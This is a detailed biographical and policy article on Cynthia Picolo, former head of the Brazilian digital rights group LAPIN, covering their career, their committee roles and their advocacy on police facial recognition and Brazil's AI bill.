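# Cynthia Picolo: career, public roles and work on AI policy in Brazil

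## From company law to the head of LAPIN

Cynthia Picolo is a Brazilian lawyer who works on data protection and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). In 2023 they headed the Laboratory of Public Policy and Internet (Laboratório de Políticas Públicas e Internet, or LAPIN), a nonprofit research and advocacy centre in Brasília. Picolo came to digital policy from company law. They started as a legal assistant in Campinas, a city in São Paulo state, and later handled international contracts for a manufacturer of industrial machines. They began training in data protection in 2020, and from 2021 took up posts on federal committees and in a coalition of digital rights groups.

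### LAPIN and the bodies around it

LAPIN is a nonprofit civil association. In *Carta de interesse em participar das eleições do CGI.br*, an August 2023 letter that Picolo signed, it calls itself an independent centre for research and action. It aims to support public policy on the regulation of digital technologies through research, public education and *articulação* (roughly, coordinating officials, activists and academics). It focuses on privacy, data protection and governance, and its ambitions extend to other Latin American countries. In the letter, which was meant to win it a vote, LAPIN also claims to have worked with federal, state and municipal governments and with the executive, the legislature and the courts, but it gives no examples.

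The Datasphere Initiative's *Laboratory for Public Policy and the Internet*, a directory profile from April 2025, lists two lines of projects at LAPIN. One covers privacy and data protection. The other covers the economic side of personal data: open data, open banking, and data portability, which is a customer's ability to move their data from one company to another. Researchers, lawyers, engineers and people from government and business contribute. LAPIN lobbies the state and also advises it, giving public decision makers technical support on digital questions they have to settle.

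LAPIN probably began as a research group at or near the University of Brasília and became a registered association around 2020, but this is inferred from limited evidence, and a founding document could overturn it. José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bonn, is a co-founder, according to *José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira*, a short biography from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, a German political foundation. Another cofounder dates their role to 2020 in *Laboratorio de Políticas Públicas e Internet*, an entry on the research portal of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). The name seems to be older, however. The Internet Society's undated biography *Bruna Santos* describes Santos as a master's student at the University of Brasília and coordinator of a "Research Lab on Public Policies and Internet (LAPIN)", whose recent projects include the draft of Brazil's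 data protection bill, which became law in 2018. As late as July 2023, an election manual by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), an alliance to which LAPIN belongs, still linked to LAPIN at a web address containing "unb", the university's abbreviation.

Bruna Santos had worked on the draft of the general data protection law (Law 13.709 of 2018, or LGPD), which governs the use of personal data, including by public bodies. Jéssica Guedes Santos (2021) points out in *Reconhecimento facial* that the law has a large gap, because it leaves public security, national defence and state security to a separate law. This gap matters a good deal when police forces buy facial recognition, software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to estimate whose it is.

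The ANPD, a federal authority, enforces the LGPD. It writes detailed rules and can punish other public bodies. According to *Cybernews* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm TozziniFreire Advogados, the ANPD approved a regulation on reporting security incidents and sanctioned Pernambuco's state welfare secretariat for violating the LGPD.

The Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br, dates from 1995 and is neither a state agency nor a non-governmental organisation. Government holds ten of its 21 seats, business four, academia three and civil society four, and all members serve unpaid. CGI.br sets the guidelines for registering web addresses that end in ".br", and a nonprofit called NIC.br manages the income from those registrations and carries out the committee's decisions. Most of CGI.br's other output consists of recommendations, some of which have been influential. In 2009 it adopted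 the principle that network operators may filter or favour traffic only on technical and ethical grounds. According to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, that text set the terms of the debate on net neutrality in the Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's basic law on internet rights.

The alliance, the Rights in Network Coalition (CDR), grew out of the campaign for the Marco Civil and has worked under a joint declaration since 2016. In July 2023 it had 56 member organisations from civil society and academia. It campaigns for universal internet access, privacy, freedom of expression and a stronger CGI.br. The CDR describes its role in the passage of the LGPD and the creation of the ANPD, between 2018 and 2020, as fundamental. It spoke at public hearings, published analyses and ran a public campaign under the slogan "Seus Dados São Você" (your data are you). It has since turned to AI. According to Transparência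 Brasil's *Open letter* (2025), the coalition and its allies, 49 organisations in all, called on members of Congress on 10 December 2025 to release the latest text of Bill 2338/2023, the main proposal for a general AI law, and to allow time to study it.

### Campinas, Ireland and Indústrias Romi

In August 2005, Picolo became an assistant in the legal department of Perez de Rezende Advocacia, a law firm in Campinas. In October 2006 they moved to a similar post at Financeira Alfa, a finance company in the same city, where they stayed until December 2008. They were then on an exchange in Ireland from January 2009 to January 2011.

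Back in Campinas, Picolo worked from April to November 2011 as a legal assistant at the Central de Penas e Medidas Alternativas, a state prison administration office that deals with alternatives to prison, such as community service. This was Picolo's only early job linked to criminal justice, but eight months as an assistant is weak evidence that it led to Picolo's later interest in police technology.

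Picolo then worked in the international department of Indústrias Romi, a machine maker in Santa Bárbara d'Oeste, near Campinas, from September 2012 to December 2014. This job made up most of their career in company law. Their title was *advogada corporativa plena*, a mid-level company lawyer. In Brazil only members of the bar may practise as an *advogado*, and the bar admits only law graduates, so Picolo must have had a law degree and a licence by then.

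Romi needed legal help in Brazil, the United States, Mexico, Uruguay, France, Spain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Picolo drafted and negotiated its international contracts. Some were for technology transfer, in which one company lets another use its designs, patents or know-how. Others covered sales, services, sponsorship and partnerships, or arrangements with distributors, who buy machines and resell them abroad, and agents, who find foreign customers for the manufacturer.

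Picolo also managed intellectual property matters and, with other departments, ran projects to restructure the company and expand its presence abroad. Picolo coordinated the outside lawyers who served Romi's foreign subsidiaries, and dealt with embassies, chambers of commerce and registry offices. The rest of the work was routine legal paperwork: minutes, legal opinions, internal policies and reports for auditors. In 2013, Picolo took two courses relevant to the job. One, at FIESP/CIESP, the industry associations of São Paulo state, covered international arbitration, a standard way to settle contract disputes between companies in different countries. The other was Romi's own beginner's course in Lean Six Sigma, a method for cutting waste and errors in production.

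This work gave Picolo transferable practice in treating technology as something lawyers can define and attach conditions to, and in working across several legal systems at once, but none of it concerned personal data or AI.

### Retraining from 2020

In 2020 Picolo took three courses: an introduction to the LGPD at the training organisation Data Privacy Brasil, a course on data protection and privacy from NIC.br and CGI.br, and one on European data protection law at the Academy of European Law. European rules also carry weight in Brazil's debate on AI regulation. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition, consumer and trade law, told a Senate committee hearing in October 2023 that people generally cite the European Union as the yardstick for that debate. Picolo spoke at the same hearing, whose minutes and transcript are in the Senado Federal's *Ata da 11ª Reunião da Comissão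 Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2023).

By 2020 Brazil had a data protection law and was setting up an authority to enforce it, and companies and public bodies needed people who understood both. Picolo took four more courses in 2021. Three were on data protection, at Data Privacy Brasil, Peck Law and the law school IDP. The fourth, also at Data Privacy Brasil, was on competition in digital markets, a subject closer to their work at Romi and to LAPIN's work on the digital economy.

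In 2022 Picolo turned to AI, with courses and events that included AI and space law at Vrije University, AI regulation for civil society at Data Privacy Brasil, technology and discrimination at the university PUCRS, and a summit on responsible AI that the institute ITS Rio organised. In 2023 they added an event on Brazil's future AI law at the Federal Justice Council (Conselho da Justiça Federal), which oversees the federal courts, and a course on digital entertainment at ITS. This record shows Picolo's attention moving from the LGPD to AI, though none of it amounts to a degree and attending a summit is little evidence of what a person knows. Picolo was still taking courses when they began committee work in 2021, a year after the introductory course.

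After the 2020 course, Picolo attended CGI.br's Brazil Internet Forum in 2022 and 2023 and took the intensive course of its School of Internet Governance in 2023. The forum is Brazil's preparatory event for the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum, whose 2022 meeting Picolo also attended. Most of the Brazilian forum's programme comes from proposals by the four sectors with seats on CGI.br, and the 2023 edition, in Uberlândia, drew more than 1,500 people in person and online. Picolo was also taught by two future allies, ITS Rio and the research association of Data Privacy Brasil, which both belong to the CDR, as LAPIN does. Because Picolo came from a machine manufacturer, the people met on these courses were probably as useful as the content.

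### The letter of August 2023

The earliest dated proof that Picolo led LAPIN is a letter to CGI.br that Picolo signed on 21 August 2023 as executive director and legal representative. In the letter, LAPIN asked to take part in that year's CGI.br elections.

Until 2003 the federal government chose every member of the committee. Since then business, academia and civil society have elected their own representatives for three-year terms. Only organisations can vote, and they must register first. To vote in 2023, an organisation had to be at least two years old, represent people in at least one whole state, and show that it had worked on internet matters. It also had to submit its documents by 22 August, and LAPIN's letter is dated the day before. Each organisation in the civil society group then had one vote, to cast between 27 November and 1 December. The four candidates with the most votes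 would take the seats, and the next four would become their alternates.

The compulsory documents included a letter of interest, signed by the organisation's legal representative, explaining why the organisation wanted to take part and describing its work on the internet. In its manual for the election, Coalizão Direitos na Rede advised applicants to keep the letter to two pages and not to write a dissertation on internet governance. LAPIN's two-page letter follows this advice and is mostly about what LAPIN is and does.

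LAPIN gave two reasons for wanting to vote. It regards multistakeholder governance, in which government, business, academia and civil society share decisions, as essential to running the internet, and it wanted to take part as a civil society organisation. It also wanted to keep following and contributing to CGI.br's work, alone or through the CDR. The coalition was about to put up candidates for the civil society seats and was asking sympathetic organisations to register and vote for them. LAPIN did not ask for a seat of its own. It may well have intended to vote for one of the coalition's candidates, though it named none in the letter.

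The letter is strong proof of Picolo's position in the organisation, because the file also had to contain the minutes of the latest board election and the legal representative's identity document, and CGI.br's electoral commission rejected organisations whose papers did not meet the requirements. It is weak evidence of Picolo's own opinions, since any director of a CDR member could have signed much the same text.

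Two months later, on 26 October 2023, Picolo spoke by video link at the Senate hearing on AI regulation. The minutes list Picolo as *diretora-presidente*, or president-director, while Picolo introduced themself as LAPIN's director and mentioned its membership of the CDR. The difference probably means little, since Picolo was acting as the organisation's head either way.

The record does not show where Picolo studied law, any human rights post before LAPIN, when they joined LAPIN or became its director, or who leads it in late 2026. The longest gap is from 2015 to 2019. Picolo left Romi at the start of that period and was studying the LGPD just after it ended, so whatever led them from contract law to data protection most likely happened in those five years.

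## Government committees, the rights coalition and the data protection council

By mid-2023 Picolo listed seven outside posts alongside the directorship of LAPIN. Two were in groups working on the federal AI strategy. The others were at a standards body, the telecoms regulator, a federal committee on government data, an international engineers' association and the CDR. Picolo gave one date range for the whole list, from 2021 to the present, so it is unclear when each post began. In 2023 they stood unsuccessfully for a seat on the council that advises the data protection authority.

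### The federal AI strategy

The Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Strategy (EBIA) is a policy document that does not legally bind companies or police. The federal science ministry, MCTI, adopted it by ministerial order on 6 April 2021 and is responsible for monitoring and evaluating it, according to MCTI's *Relatório de Acompanhamento das Atividades* (2022). The strategy, *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*, contains nine thematic axes, a diagnosis of AI in Brazil and abroad, and a set of state actions. It calls for constant monitoring and adjustment because the technology was expected to develop faster and faster.

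A governance committee does that monitoring. Public bodies, companies, civil society organisations and individual specialists sit on it, according to the OECD's entry *Governance Committee of the Brazilian AI Strategy*. Picolo co-coordinated the ministry's working group on axis 9 (public security) and was a member of the group on axis 1 (legislation, regulation and ethical use).

The public security post matters more for Picolo's later work because the LGPD does not cover public security. A co-coordinator from a digital rights group could raise questions with the ministry about police purchases of facial recognition, but the strategy gave the group no power to stop a purchase. The committee's secretariat wrote the official progress report for 2021, about 60 pages long, using information the members sent in.

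Others at LAPIN also took part in this work. José Renato, presumably the co-founder Laranjeira de Pereira, attended for LAPIN when the governance committee met online on 5 December 2023. Any rights group's views had to compete there with many from industry and government. MCTI's *8ª Reunião do Grupo de Governança da Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial* (2023) also lists attendees from the national confederation of industry, the trade associations for software and electronics, the state data-processing company Serpro, and several ministries and research institutes.

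The federal government has since added a Brazilian AI plan, the PBIA, which has its own high-level council, executive committee and thematic chambers. The Senado Federal later evaluated the strategy and the plan as one national policy, to judge whether they fit together and whether the government can carry them out. It is unclear what happened to the axis groups or how long Picolo stayed in them.

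### Standards, telecoms and government data

Picolo was a member of the AI study committee at ABNT, the private nonprofit association that publishes Brazil's technical standards. These committees draft national standards and prepare Brazil's position on international ones. Companies follow the standards voluntarily unless a law or regulation refers to them. Committee members can still have real influence, because regulators that have to define adequate testing or documentation often borrow a definition from an existing standard.

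At Anatel, the telecoms regulator, Picolo was an expert in the international subgroup of GT-Ciber, a technical group on cybersecurity. The group helps Anatel apply its security rules for telecoms operators, but Anatel keeps the power to make and enforce them.

The Central Data Governance Committee had more authority. The federal government created it by decree in 2019 to set the rules for sharing citizens' data among federal bodies, including how freely each kind of data may circulate. At first only officials sat on it, but in September 2022 the Supreme Court told the government to make its membership more plural and independent. Picolo therefore probably joined after that ruling, not in 2021.

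Picolo was a researcher for Planet Positive 2030, a programme of the IEEE, an international association of engineers that also writes technical standards. The programme's volunteers study how technology can help repair environmental damage. It has no official powers. Of her posts, this is the furthest from LAPIN's usual subjects.

Picolo's own account is the only evidence for these four posts, and it includes no minutes or named outputs. This is common, because committees seldom credit individual members for what they produce. But it means nobody can tell from the titles whether Picolo drafted texts, argued in meetings or mostly listened.

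### The coalition's AI working group

The coalition post is much better documented. Picolo coordinated the CDR's working group on AI, and on 30 June 2022 Picolo emailed the coalition's proposals to a Senate commission of jurists set up to draft an AI law. The coalition, which then had 51 member organisations, covered the definition of AI, competition, copyright and levels of risk in its paper (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2022). Picolo copied the email to the coalition's secretariat and to IP.rec, a research institute in Recife. Picolo was evidently acting for the coalition by then, but the email does not prove that they wrote the paper.

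Picolo signed the email as *diretora* (director) of LAPIN, so they held that title nearly fourteen months before the letter to CGI.br. The title alone does not show that Picolo already headed the organisation, because LAPIN may have had more than one director at the time.

The commission's 18 jurists published a draft in December 2022, and Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced it as Bill 2338/2023 the following May. The coalition responded in August with a technical note by Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), writing for LAPIN. Azevedo is Picolo, whose full name is Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo. Ladyane Souza and Maria Paula Russo Riva of the organisation Me Representa reviewed the text. Much of the note sets clauses of the bill beside replacement wording, which a senator's staff can copy directly into an amendment. Among the documents produced through Picolo's outside posts, this note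 is the strongest evidence of Picolo's own work because it names only three authors.

The coalition has no vote or official seat in Congress, so it depends on persuasion. Its AI group was still lobbying two years later. On 7 August 2025 the coalition sent the Chamber of Deputies' special committee on AI two short papers by the group, on the bill's list of rights and on its risk categories, and asked for a meeting. The covering letter, Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), credits the group as a whole. The Senado Federal lists Paula Guedes as the group's researcher in the record of a hearing. Neither document shows whether Picolo was still coordinating the group in 2025.

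### The 2023 selection for the data protection council

The National Council for the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy (CNPD) advises the ANPD. Thirteen of its 23 seats go to groups outside the state. Civil society organisations, research institutions and employers' confederations have three seats each, while businesses that handle personal data and labour organisations have two each. These members serve two-year terms, renewable once, and may not sit on CGI.br at the same time.

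The ANPD opened five calls for candidates on 30 May 2023, one for each group. An organisation could nominate one person for a seat and had to document its own record, the nominee's qualifications and the link between the two. The ANPD had received only 19 candidacies when it considered extending the deadline, and it needed at least 39 to offer three names for each of the 13 seats (ANPD, 2023). The first selection, in 2021, had drawn more than 100. If too few people came forward, the law allowed the president to choose members freely on the advice of the minister who heads the Casa Civil, the president's office. The directors wanted to avoid that, so they gave organisations another 15 days.

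By the new deadline of 18 July, 72 people had applied, 57 of them new candidates and 15 seeking a second term. Picolo stood under the civil society call, and the ANPD published their CV with the candidacy. The directors had to weigh each organisation's work on data protection, each candidate's experience and how far they could represent others, as well as diversity of race, ethnicity, gender and region, according to the proposal put to a vote (ANPD, 2023).

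The directors agreed on the names in a technical meeting, and Nairane Farias Rabelo Leitão, the director in charge of the file, signed the proposal on the evening of 27 July. Her four colleagues had all approved it by shortly after noon the next day, ten days after applications closed. ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo do Conselho Diretor nº 19/2023* (2023) records no vote against.

Each list was meant to have three names, but two of the three lists for employers' confederations had only two. The first civil society list included Bruno Bioni of Data Privacy Brasil and Chiara de Teffé of ITS Rio. It is not known whether Picolo was on any of the civil society lists.

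President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva made the appointments on 25 June 2024, almost eleven months later. The CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025* (2025) names four people for civil society: Bioni, Isabella Henriques of the children's rights organisation Instituto Alana, Raquel Saraiva of IP.rec, and Ricardo Alexandre de Oliveira. Picolo is not listed as a full member or an alternate. Civil society had three seats, each with an alternate, so two of the six places seem to have stayed empty. Associations for online retail, the internet of things and pension funds backed de Oliveira, which suggests that the government interpreted "civil society" broadly. The CDR still had at least one member organisation on the council, through Bioni.

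### What a seat on the council allows

In *Participação social e proteção de dados*, Avelino, Fonseca and Pompeu (2023), researchers at the federal research institute Ipea, place the data protection council (CNPD) between two Brazilian traditions. Advisory councils serve a particular public authority, while policy councils let organised groups help run a field of policy. Their model of a policy council is the National Health Council, where non-governmental members are chosen by election and the federal government holds only six of the 48 seats. The CNPD also has a majority from outside government, but it can only advise, and the president picks its members from lists that officials draw up.

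Unlike in the CGI.br elections, a candidate like Picolo therefore could not win the seat through the support of other rights groups. The ANPD's directors decided first, and then the president, who heads the government that the council is supposed to advise.

Those who did get seats lost much of their time to delays. Bioni, a member from August 2021, waited three months for the first meeting, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Prestação de Contas Mandato 2021-2023* (2023). He failed to become coordinator of any working group but joined the one on education. He wrote a note to the ANPD arguing that money from a public fund for collective rights should pay for teaching and research on data protection. In May 2023, *Nota pública pela retomada do funcionamento do Conselho Nacional* (2023) called for the council to resume work and warned that its inactivity could weaken data protection in Brazil.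 The outside members' terms expired on 8 August 2023, and their seats were vacant for more than ten months.

The second council was more productive. It held five ordinary meetings between August 2024 and June 2025, and its working groups held about 60 more. In June 2025 it gave the ANPD more than 800 pages of material for a national data protection policy, though the ANPD may use or discard any of it.

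Members suggested twelve themes for the policy, including Picolo's two main subjects, AI and public security, but the CNPD set up working groups on education, compliance, data governance, economic development and open data. Public security returned in November 2024, when the council listed six priorities for the ANPD's regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026. One was private companies' handling of personal data for public security purposes, which could cover firms that run surveillance systems for the police. A civil society member can thus get a neglected subject onto the regulator's list, which is useful, although a listed subject is still far from becoming a rule.

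The council can also take a public position on legislation. In June 2025 its members voted unanimously to oppose a text in the Chamber of Deputies that would free churches and political parties from some duties under the LGPD.

Organisations without a seat on the council can give their views indirectly, through its members. When Bioni was reappointed, he wrote in Data Privacy Brasil's *Recondução ao CNPD 2024-2026* (2024) that his programme was a living document and that he was revising it after conversations with the people and organisations that had backed him. LAPIN could have passed on its views this way, but there is no evidence that it did.

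The policy was still unfinished a year after the council delivered its material. In June 2026, after six months of preparation, Data Privacy Brasil's *Política Nacional de Proteção de Dados* (2026), a civil society proposal, set out to support the council's recommendations and make the policy more concrete. The government had also moved in 2025 to turn the ANPD into a regulatory agency, with changes that affected the council, and the council's president, Lílian Cintra de Melo, proposed postponing a vote on new internal rules until 2026, according to the minutes of CNPD (2025).

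The two-year terms that began in June 2024 have run out. There is no sign that Picolo stood again, and no record of any other outside post that they took up between 2024 and 2026.

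## Work on police facial recognition and the AI bill

Picolo's recorded views on police facial recognition and the AI bill come almost entirely from two 2023 documents. In the August technical note, written for the CDR, Picolo and two LAPIN colleagues asked senators to ban police use of the technology. In October, Picolo gave a ten-minute speech on AI regulation to a Senate committee and did not mention facial recognition. Picolo is not known to have argued for the ban individually in any interview, article or conference talk.

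### The missing law on police data

Under the LGPD, a facial image that identifies someone is sensitive data, and processing it requires the person's consent or one of a few other legal grounds. Article 4 lifts these limits in fields that the LGPD leaves to a separate law, including criminal investigation, security and defence. That law may allow only proportionate and strictly necessary measures.

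The ANPD still has a limited role. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil*, a 2024 book chapter, notes that the same article requires the authority to issue opinions or recommendations on the excluded processing and to request impact assessments, which are written analyses of the risks to the people whose data an agency uses. But it has no direct authority over police projects, according to *Surveillance Algorithms*, a journalist's report that seems to date from late 2025.

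Congress had not passed the separate law at that point. Two narrower bills were also pending, one with rules on transparency and audits (2.144/2021) and one for a temporary moratorium (3.495/2019). In July 2026, a bill to regulate facial recognition cameras reached the voting agenda of the full Chamber, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). It is unclear whether the deputies voted on it, or whether it would count as the law that article 4 calls for.

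Since 2019, a justice ministry order has let states buy facial recognition with money from the National Public Security Fund. The order contains no transparency safeguards. CESeC, a research centre on security and citizenship, tracks police use of the technology. In *Sistemas de IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, a set of slides for the Chamber of Deputies, CESeC coordinator Pablo Nunes counted 442 projects in Brazil that could watch 87 million people.

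### Article 15 and the proposed ban

Article 15 of the original AI bill allowed police to use continuous remote biometric identification in public places only if a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it as part of a case against a particular person. It also limited this use to crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, searches for victims or missing people, and crimes in progress.

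Azevedo and colleagues opposed all of this. They proposed adding biometric identification for public security to the bill's list of banned uses, whether police run it live or on stored footage. This broad ban would stop police from scanning a crowd with cameras, and apparently also stop a detective from checking a face in a shop's recording against a police database.

They also asked for a ban on predictive policing, meaning software that estimates a person's risk of offending or searches large data sets for hidden patterns in crimes linked to individuals. The bill classed these systems as high risk, so police could use them subject to extra duties. The authors argued that this classification amounted to approval.

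They warned that article 15 left room for police to store images of everyone indefinitely in case they proved useful later. That is a fair reading, since the clause had no deletion rule, although it left the safeguards to a later law. They also spotted a contradiction in the exception for crimes in progress, since nobody can get a judge's permission in advance for a crime that is happening now. They concluded that the article would be unconstitutional, because the constitution allows arrests without a warrant in such cases. This constitutional objection is weaker than the practical one, because requiring police to get permission to scan faces doesn't stop them from making arrests without it.

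Article 15 was also stricter than the note implies. No specific federal law existed, so the clause as drafted would have barred police from using live recognition in public places until Congress passed one.

### Wanted people and false alarms

Police and state governments defend the cameras mainly by pointing to arrests. Freitas, Sousa and Nora (2025), in *A aplicação da tecnologia de reconhecimento facial na segurança pública brasileira*, summarise the usual argument that the technology protects citizens, prevents crime and helps police find wanted people. *Regulating Facial Recognition in Brazil* reports that a pilot in Rio de Janeiro led to 63 arrests between March and October 2019 and helped police find two missing people and five vehicles. It also reports that cameras in Paraíba helped police arrest 25 people during the São João festivities of 2022. Finding a fugitive is a real benefit,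 but these figures don't show how many people the police would have caught without the cameras.

Against this, Azevedo and colleagues cite a trial in Wales, where police tried face scanning at more than a dozen public events. In one test, more than nine in ten of the software's almost 2,500 alerts pointed to an innocent person. Their source is a 2018 newspaper column, so the figures are poor evidence about the software police buy now.

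The arithmetic behind them has held up better. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, including 20 who are wanted, and the software finds 18 of the 20 but wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It will produce about 100 false alarms and 18 correct matches, even though it is right about 99.9% of the people it scans. Because wanted people are rare in any crowd, false alarms can far outnumber correct matches even when the error rate is small.

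The Brazilian figures fit this pattern, though they are incomplete. In the first phase of the Rio pilot, 34 cameras in Copacabana captured 2,993,692 facial images, and the software linked 2,465 of them to a record. Even if all 63 arrests came from those links, only about one link in 39 led to an arrest. Not all the others were errors, since one person can appear in many images. During four days of Carnival in Feira de Santana, Bahia, the system's efficacy rate, presumably the share of alerts that ended in an arrest, was below 4%.

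The police also answer that a person checks each alert, and Rio's military police said that operators threw out false matches immediately. Picolo came closest to answering this defence in earlier work with Azevedo and colleagues, which addressed a version of it in which trained staff supervise the system and answer for mistakes. They argued that supervision cannot fix a technology with such a capacity to discriminate, and that the bill's own principle of precaution rules it out.

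One case suggests that human checks can fail. In November 2023, officers at a festival in Aracaju, in the north-east, detained a young Black woman whom the system had confused with a wanted person. According to *Surveillance Algorithms*, the officers confirmed the mistake only after her parents brought her identity document to the station. The note does not weigh such harms against the benefit of catching fugitives, which is a serious omission for anyone who puts much weight on that benefit.

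### Race

The note's discussion of racial bias starts from a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ were more accurate for white men than for Black people and women. They tested software that guesses a person's gender, not software that matches a face to an identity, so their results give a reason to suspect bias in police systems but don't measure it. Nunes told the Chamber that studies from 2025 still find such biases despite technical progress.

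Researchers counted 151 arrests through facial recognition in four Brazilian states from March to October 2019. They knew the person's race in 42 cases, and 90.5% of those people were Black. This is probably the origin of the common claim that nine in ten people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil are Black, though 42 cases from one year is a small sample for such a broad claim. Still, 90.5% is far higher than the Black share of Brazil's prisoners in 2019, which was 66.7%, or the share of Brazilians who described themselves as Black or mixed-race in 2021, which was about 56%.

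Racial disparities in the matches may come more from police data than from the software. Thallita Lima of CESeC explains in *Surveillance Algorithms* that the cameras compare passers-by with a national list of people who have outstanding warrants. If most people on the list are Black, most people correctly matched will be Black, and many of those falsely matched may be too. More accurate software would therefore fix only part of the problem. Azevedo and colleagues make a similar point, blaming the racist history of police databases as well as the software's low accuracy.

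Leonardo Parentoni, a law professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, offered an alternative to a ban at the October hearing where Picolo spoke. He argued that the law should require the highest accuracy available in fields such as public security and health. That would address false alarms, and perhaps unequal error rates, but not the warrant list.

### Surveillance and secrecy

Azevedo and colleagues also objected to mass surveillance, arguing that people who know the state can identify them anywhere will be afraid to join a protest, and that constant monitoring without cause violates privacy and freedom of association. An accuracy standard would not answer this objection either. Because it would apply even to a perfect system, it supports a complete ban more strongly than the error rates do. It is also harder to test, and the note does not measure how many Brazilians have changed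 their behaviour.

There is better evidence that surveillance is spreading beyond its original purpose. In July 2021 the governor of Bahia announced an expansion from Feira de Santana to 76 more cities, with 4,095 cameras. He said he also hoped to connect private cameras at banks, shopping centres and housing complexes. Nina da Hora, a computer scientist who runs a digital rights institute, says in *Surveillance Algorithms* that authorities have already used facial recognition to monitor protests, football supporters and street Carnival.

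LAPIN's main work on secrecy is *Vigilância por lentes opacas* ("surveillance through opaque lenses"), an October 2024 study with CESeC. The researchers examined 50 cases of facial recognition in public security across Brazil's five regions. They measured active transparency (what public bodies publish unprompted) and passive transparency (what they disclose on request). Biometric Update's *Brazilian groups call for ban on facial recognition* reports that most projects fell short of minimum standards.

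Only a few states gave the researchers data on results. Among those, Bahia had the most arrests, more than half of them for minor crimes. This weakens the police's best argument, since a system that mostly catches minor offenders is harder to justify than one that catches murderers. Bahia was expected to spend about $126 million on its system by July 2026. The state government calls the project a success. Lima replies that crime has not fallen and that killings by police have risen, but many other things affect both trends, so neither shows what effect the cameras had. Too few states reported results to tell whether Bahia is typical.

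Picolo's part in the study is unknown, as are the names of the LAPIN staff who worked on it. The same is true of LAPIN's guide to smart cities, which it produced with the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 and the research centre InternetLab. Paulo José Lara of ARTICLE 19 described the guide in Devex's *Q&A* (2022), a sponsored interview, but did not name its authors. The guide covers data protection, public purchasing and the adoption of technologies that may violate privacy, and it addresses governments and companies. It is relevant to policing because Brazilian cities often introduce facial recognition through smart city programmes.

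Picolo signed detailed proposals on secrecy in the August 2023 note. Under these proposals, public bodies would have to publish, for each AI system, how it works, its risks, its supplier and price, who can see the personal data, and how people can contest its use. If a supplier claimed trade secrecy, the body would at least have to disclose the type of algorithm and its inputs and outputs, and outside experts would audit it regularly. Rules like these would be the fallback if Congress refused to ban police facial recognition.

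### The speech to the Senate

Picolo's speech of 26 October 2023 is the best evidence of their own priorities. It was about the environment, work, cultural diversity and the structure of regulation, according to the Senado Federal transcript, *Notas Taquigráficas* (2023). Other speakers had raised facial recognition that morning, and the coalition had already sent its note, so Picolo may have chosen subjects that needed more attention.

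On the environment, Picolo wanted developers to disclose how much energy their systems use, what equipment they run on and where they store data. They also wanted the regulator to be able to limit the use of natural resources, after consulting technical experts and civil society, since otherwise it could only collect documents. They said that a data centre under construction in Uruguay would use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much as 55,000 people drink or use at home. They also said that training large models emits nearly five times as much carbon as an average car does in its lifetime. The August note traces that comparison to a 2019 magazine article about a single model, so it is weak evidence for a claim about large models in general.

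Picolo described people who label data and moderate content for low pay, some of whom have to look at violent material. Picolo also discussed drivers whose rides an algorithm assigns, and asked that workers know the criteria such systems use and help set them, perhaps through a council. Picolo argued that AI should preserve Brazil's roughly 274 Indigenous languages, because leaving them out could erase ways of life.

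Picolo proposed a central body to coordinate the existing regulators, each of which would keep its powers over its own sector, and said that oversight would be fragmented without one. A UNESCO assessment of Brazil's readiness for AI, which LAPIN was supporting, had already found this problem. Senator Marcos Pontes, who chaired that part of the hearing, had just argued that no single agency could understand every sector, and proposed a council of existing regulators instead. The two positions are fairly close, because both leave most of the expertise with the existing regulators.

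The deeper disagreement was over how much to regulate. Ana Carla Bliacheriene of the University of São Paulo said that fear and punishment had shaped the bill more than proper risk analysis had. Rodrigo Badaró, a member of the council that oversees public prosecutors, asked whether it might be better to wait for harms to appear. Picolo said that principles alone were not enough and that the law had to give practical effect to rights and liability. They answered complaints that the bill did nothing for opportunity by saying that promoting industry was a job for public policy, such as the EBIA, and that the bill already provided for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing new products.

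Picolo did not discuss human extinction in the speech, but the August note mentions it briefly. Its three authors described talk of AI leading to extinction as sensationalism, some of it from developers themselves, that distracts from harm already under way, including disinformation, data leaks, racist and sexist content, help with cyberattacks and the exploitation of poorly paid workers. The note does not argue that the extinction risk is small, so it is better evidence of what Picolo wanted senators to work on than of a considered view on the danger. The authors did take the lethal risk of autonomous weapons seriously and asked for a ban on them.

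### What became of the proposals

The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024, after senators proposed almost 200 amendments, as Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) reports. It reached the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), and went to a special committee. The CDR was still asking to see the latest text that December. It is unclear whether the Chamber has voted on the bill since.

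On facial recognition, Picolo and their co-authors got a ban with exceptions that remove most of its substance. The Senate's text prohibits live biometric identification in public places, except for criminal investigations with a judge's approval, searches for victims and missing people, serious crimes in progress, and the arrest of fugitives and people with outstanding warrants. The original article 15 did not list warrants. Brazilian police use the cameras largely to find people with outstanding warrants, so this exception would let them continue much of what they already do.

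Picolo's request for a coordinating body fared better. The Senate's text gives the ANPD that role and lets sector regulators keep their own powers. The August note had suggested the ANPD could take on AI if it got more powers, money and expert staff. Many others, including senators, wanted some form of coordination, so the match does not show that Picolo persuaded anyone.
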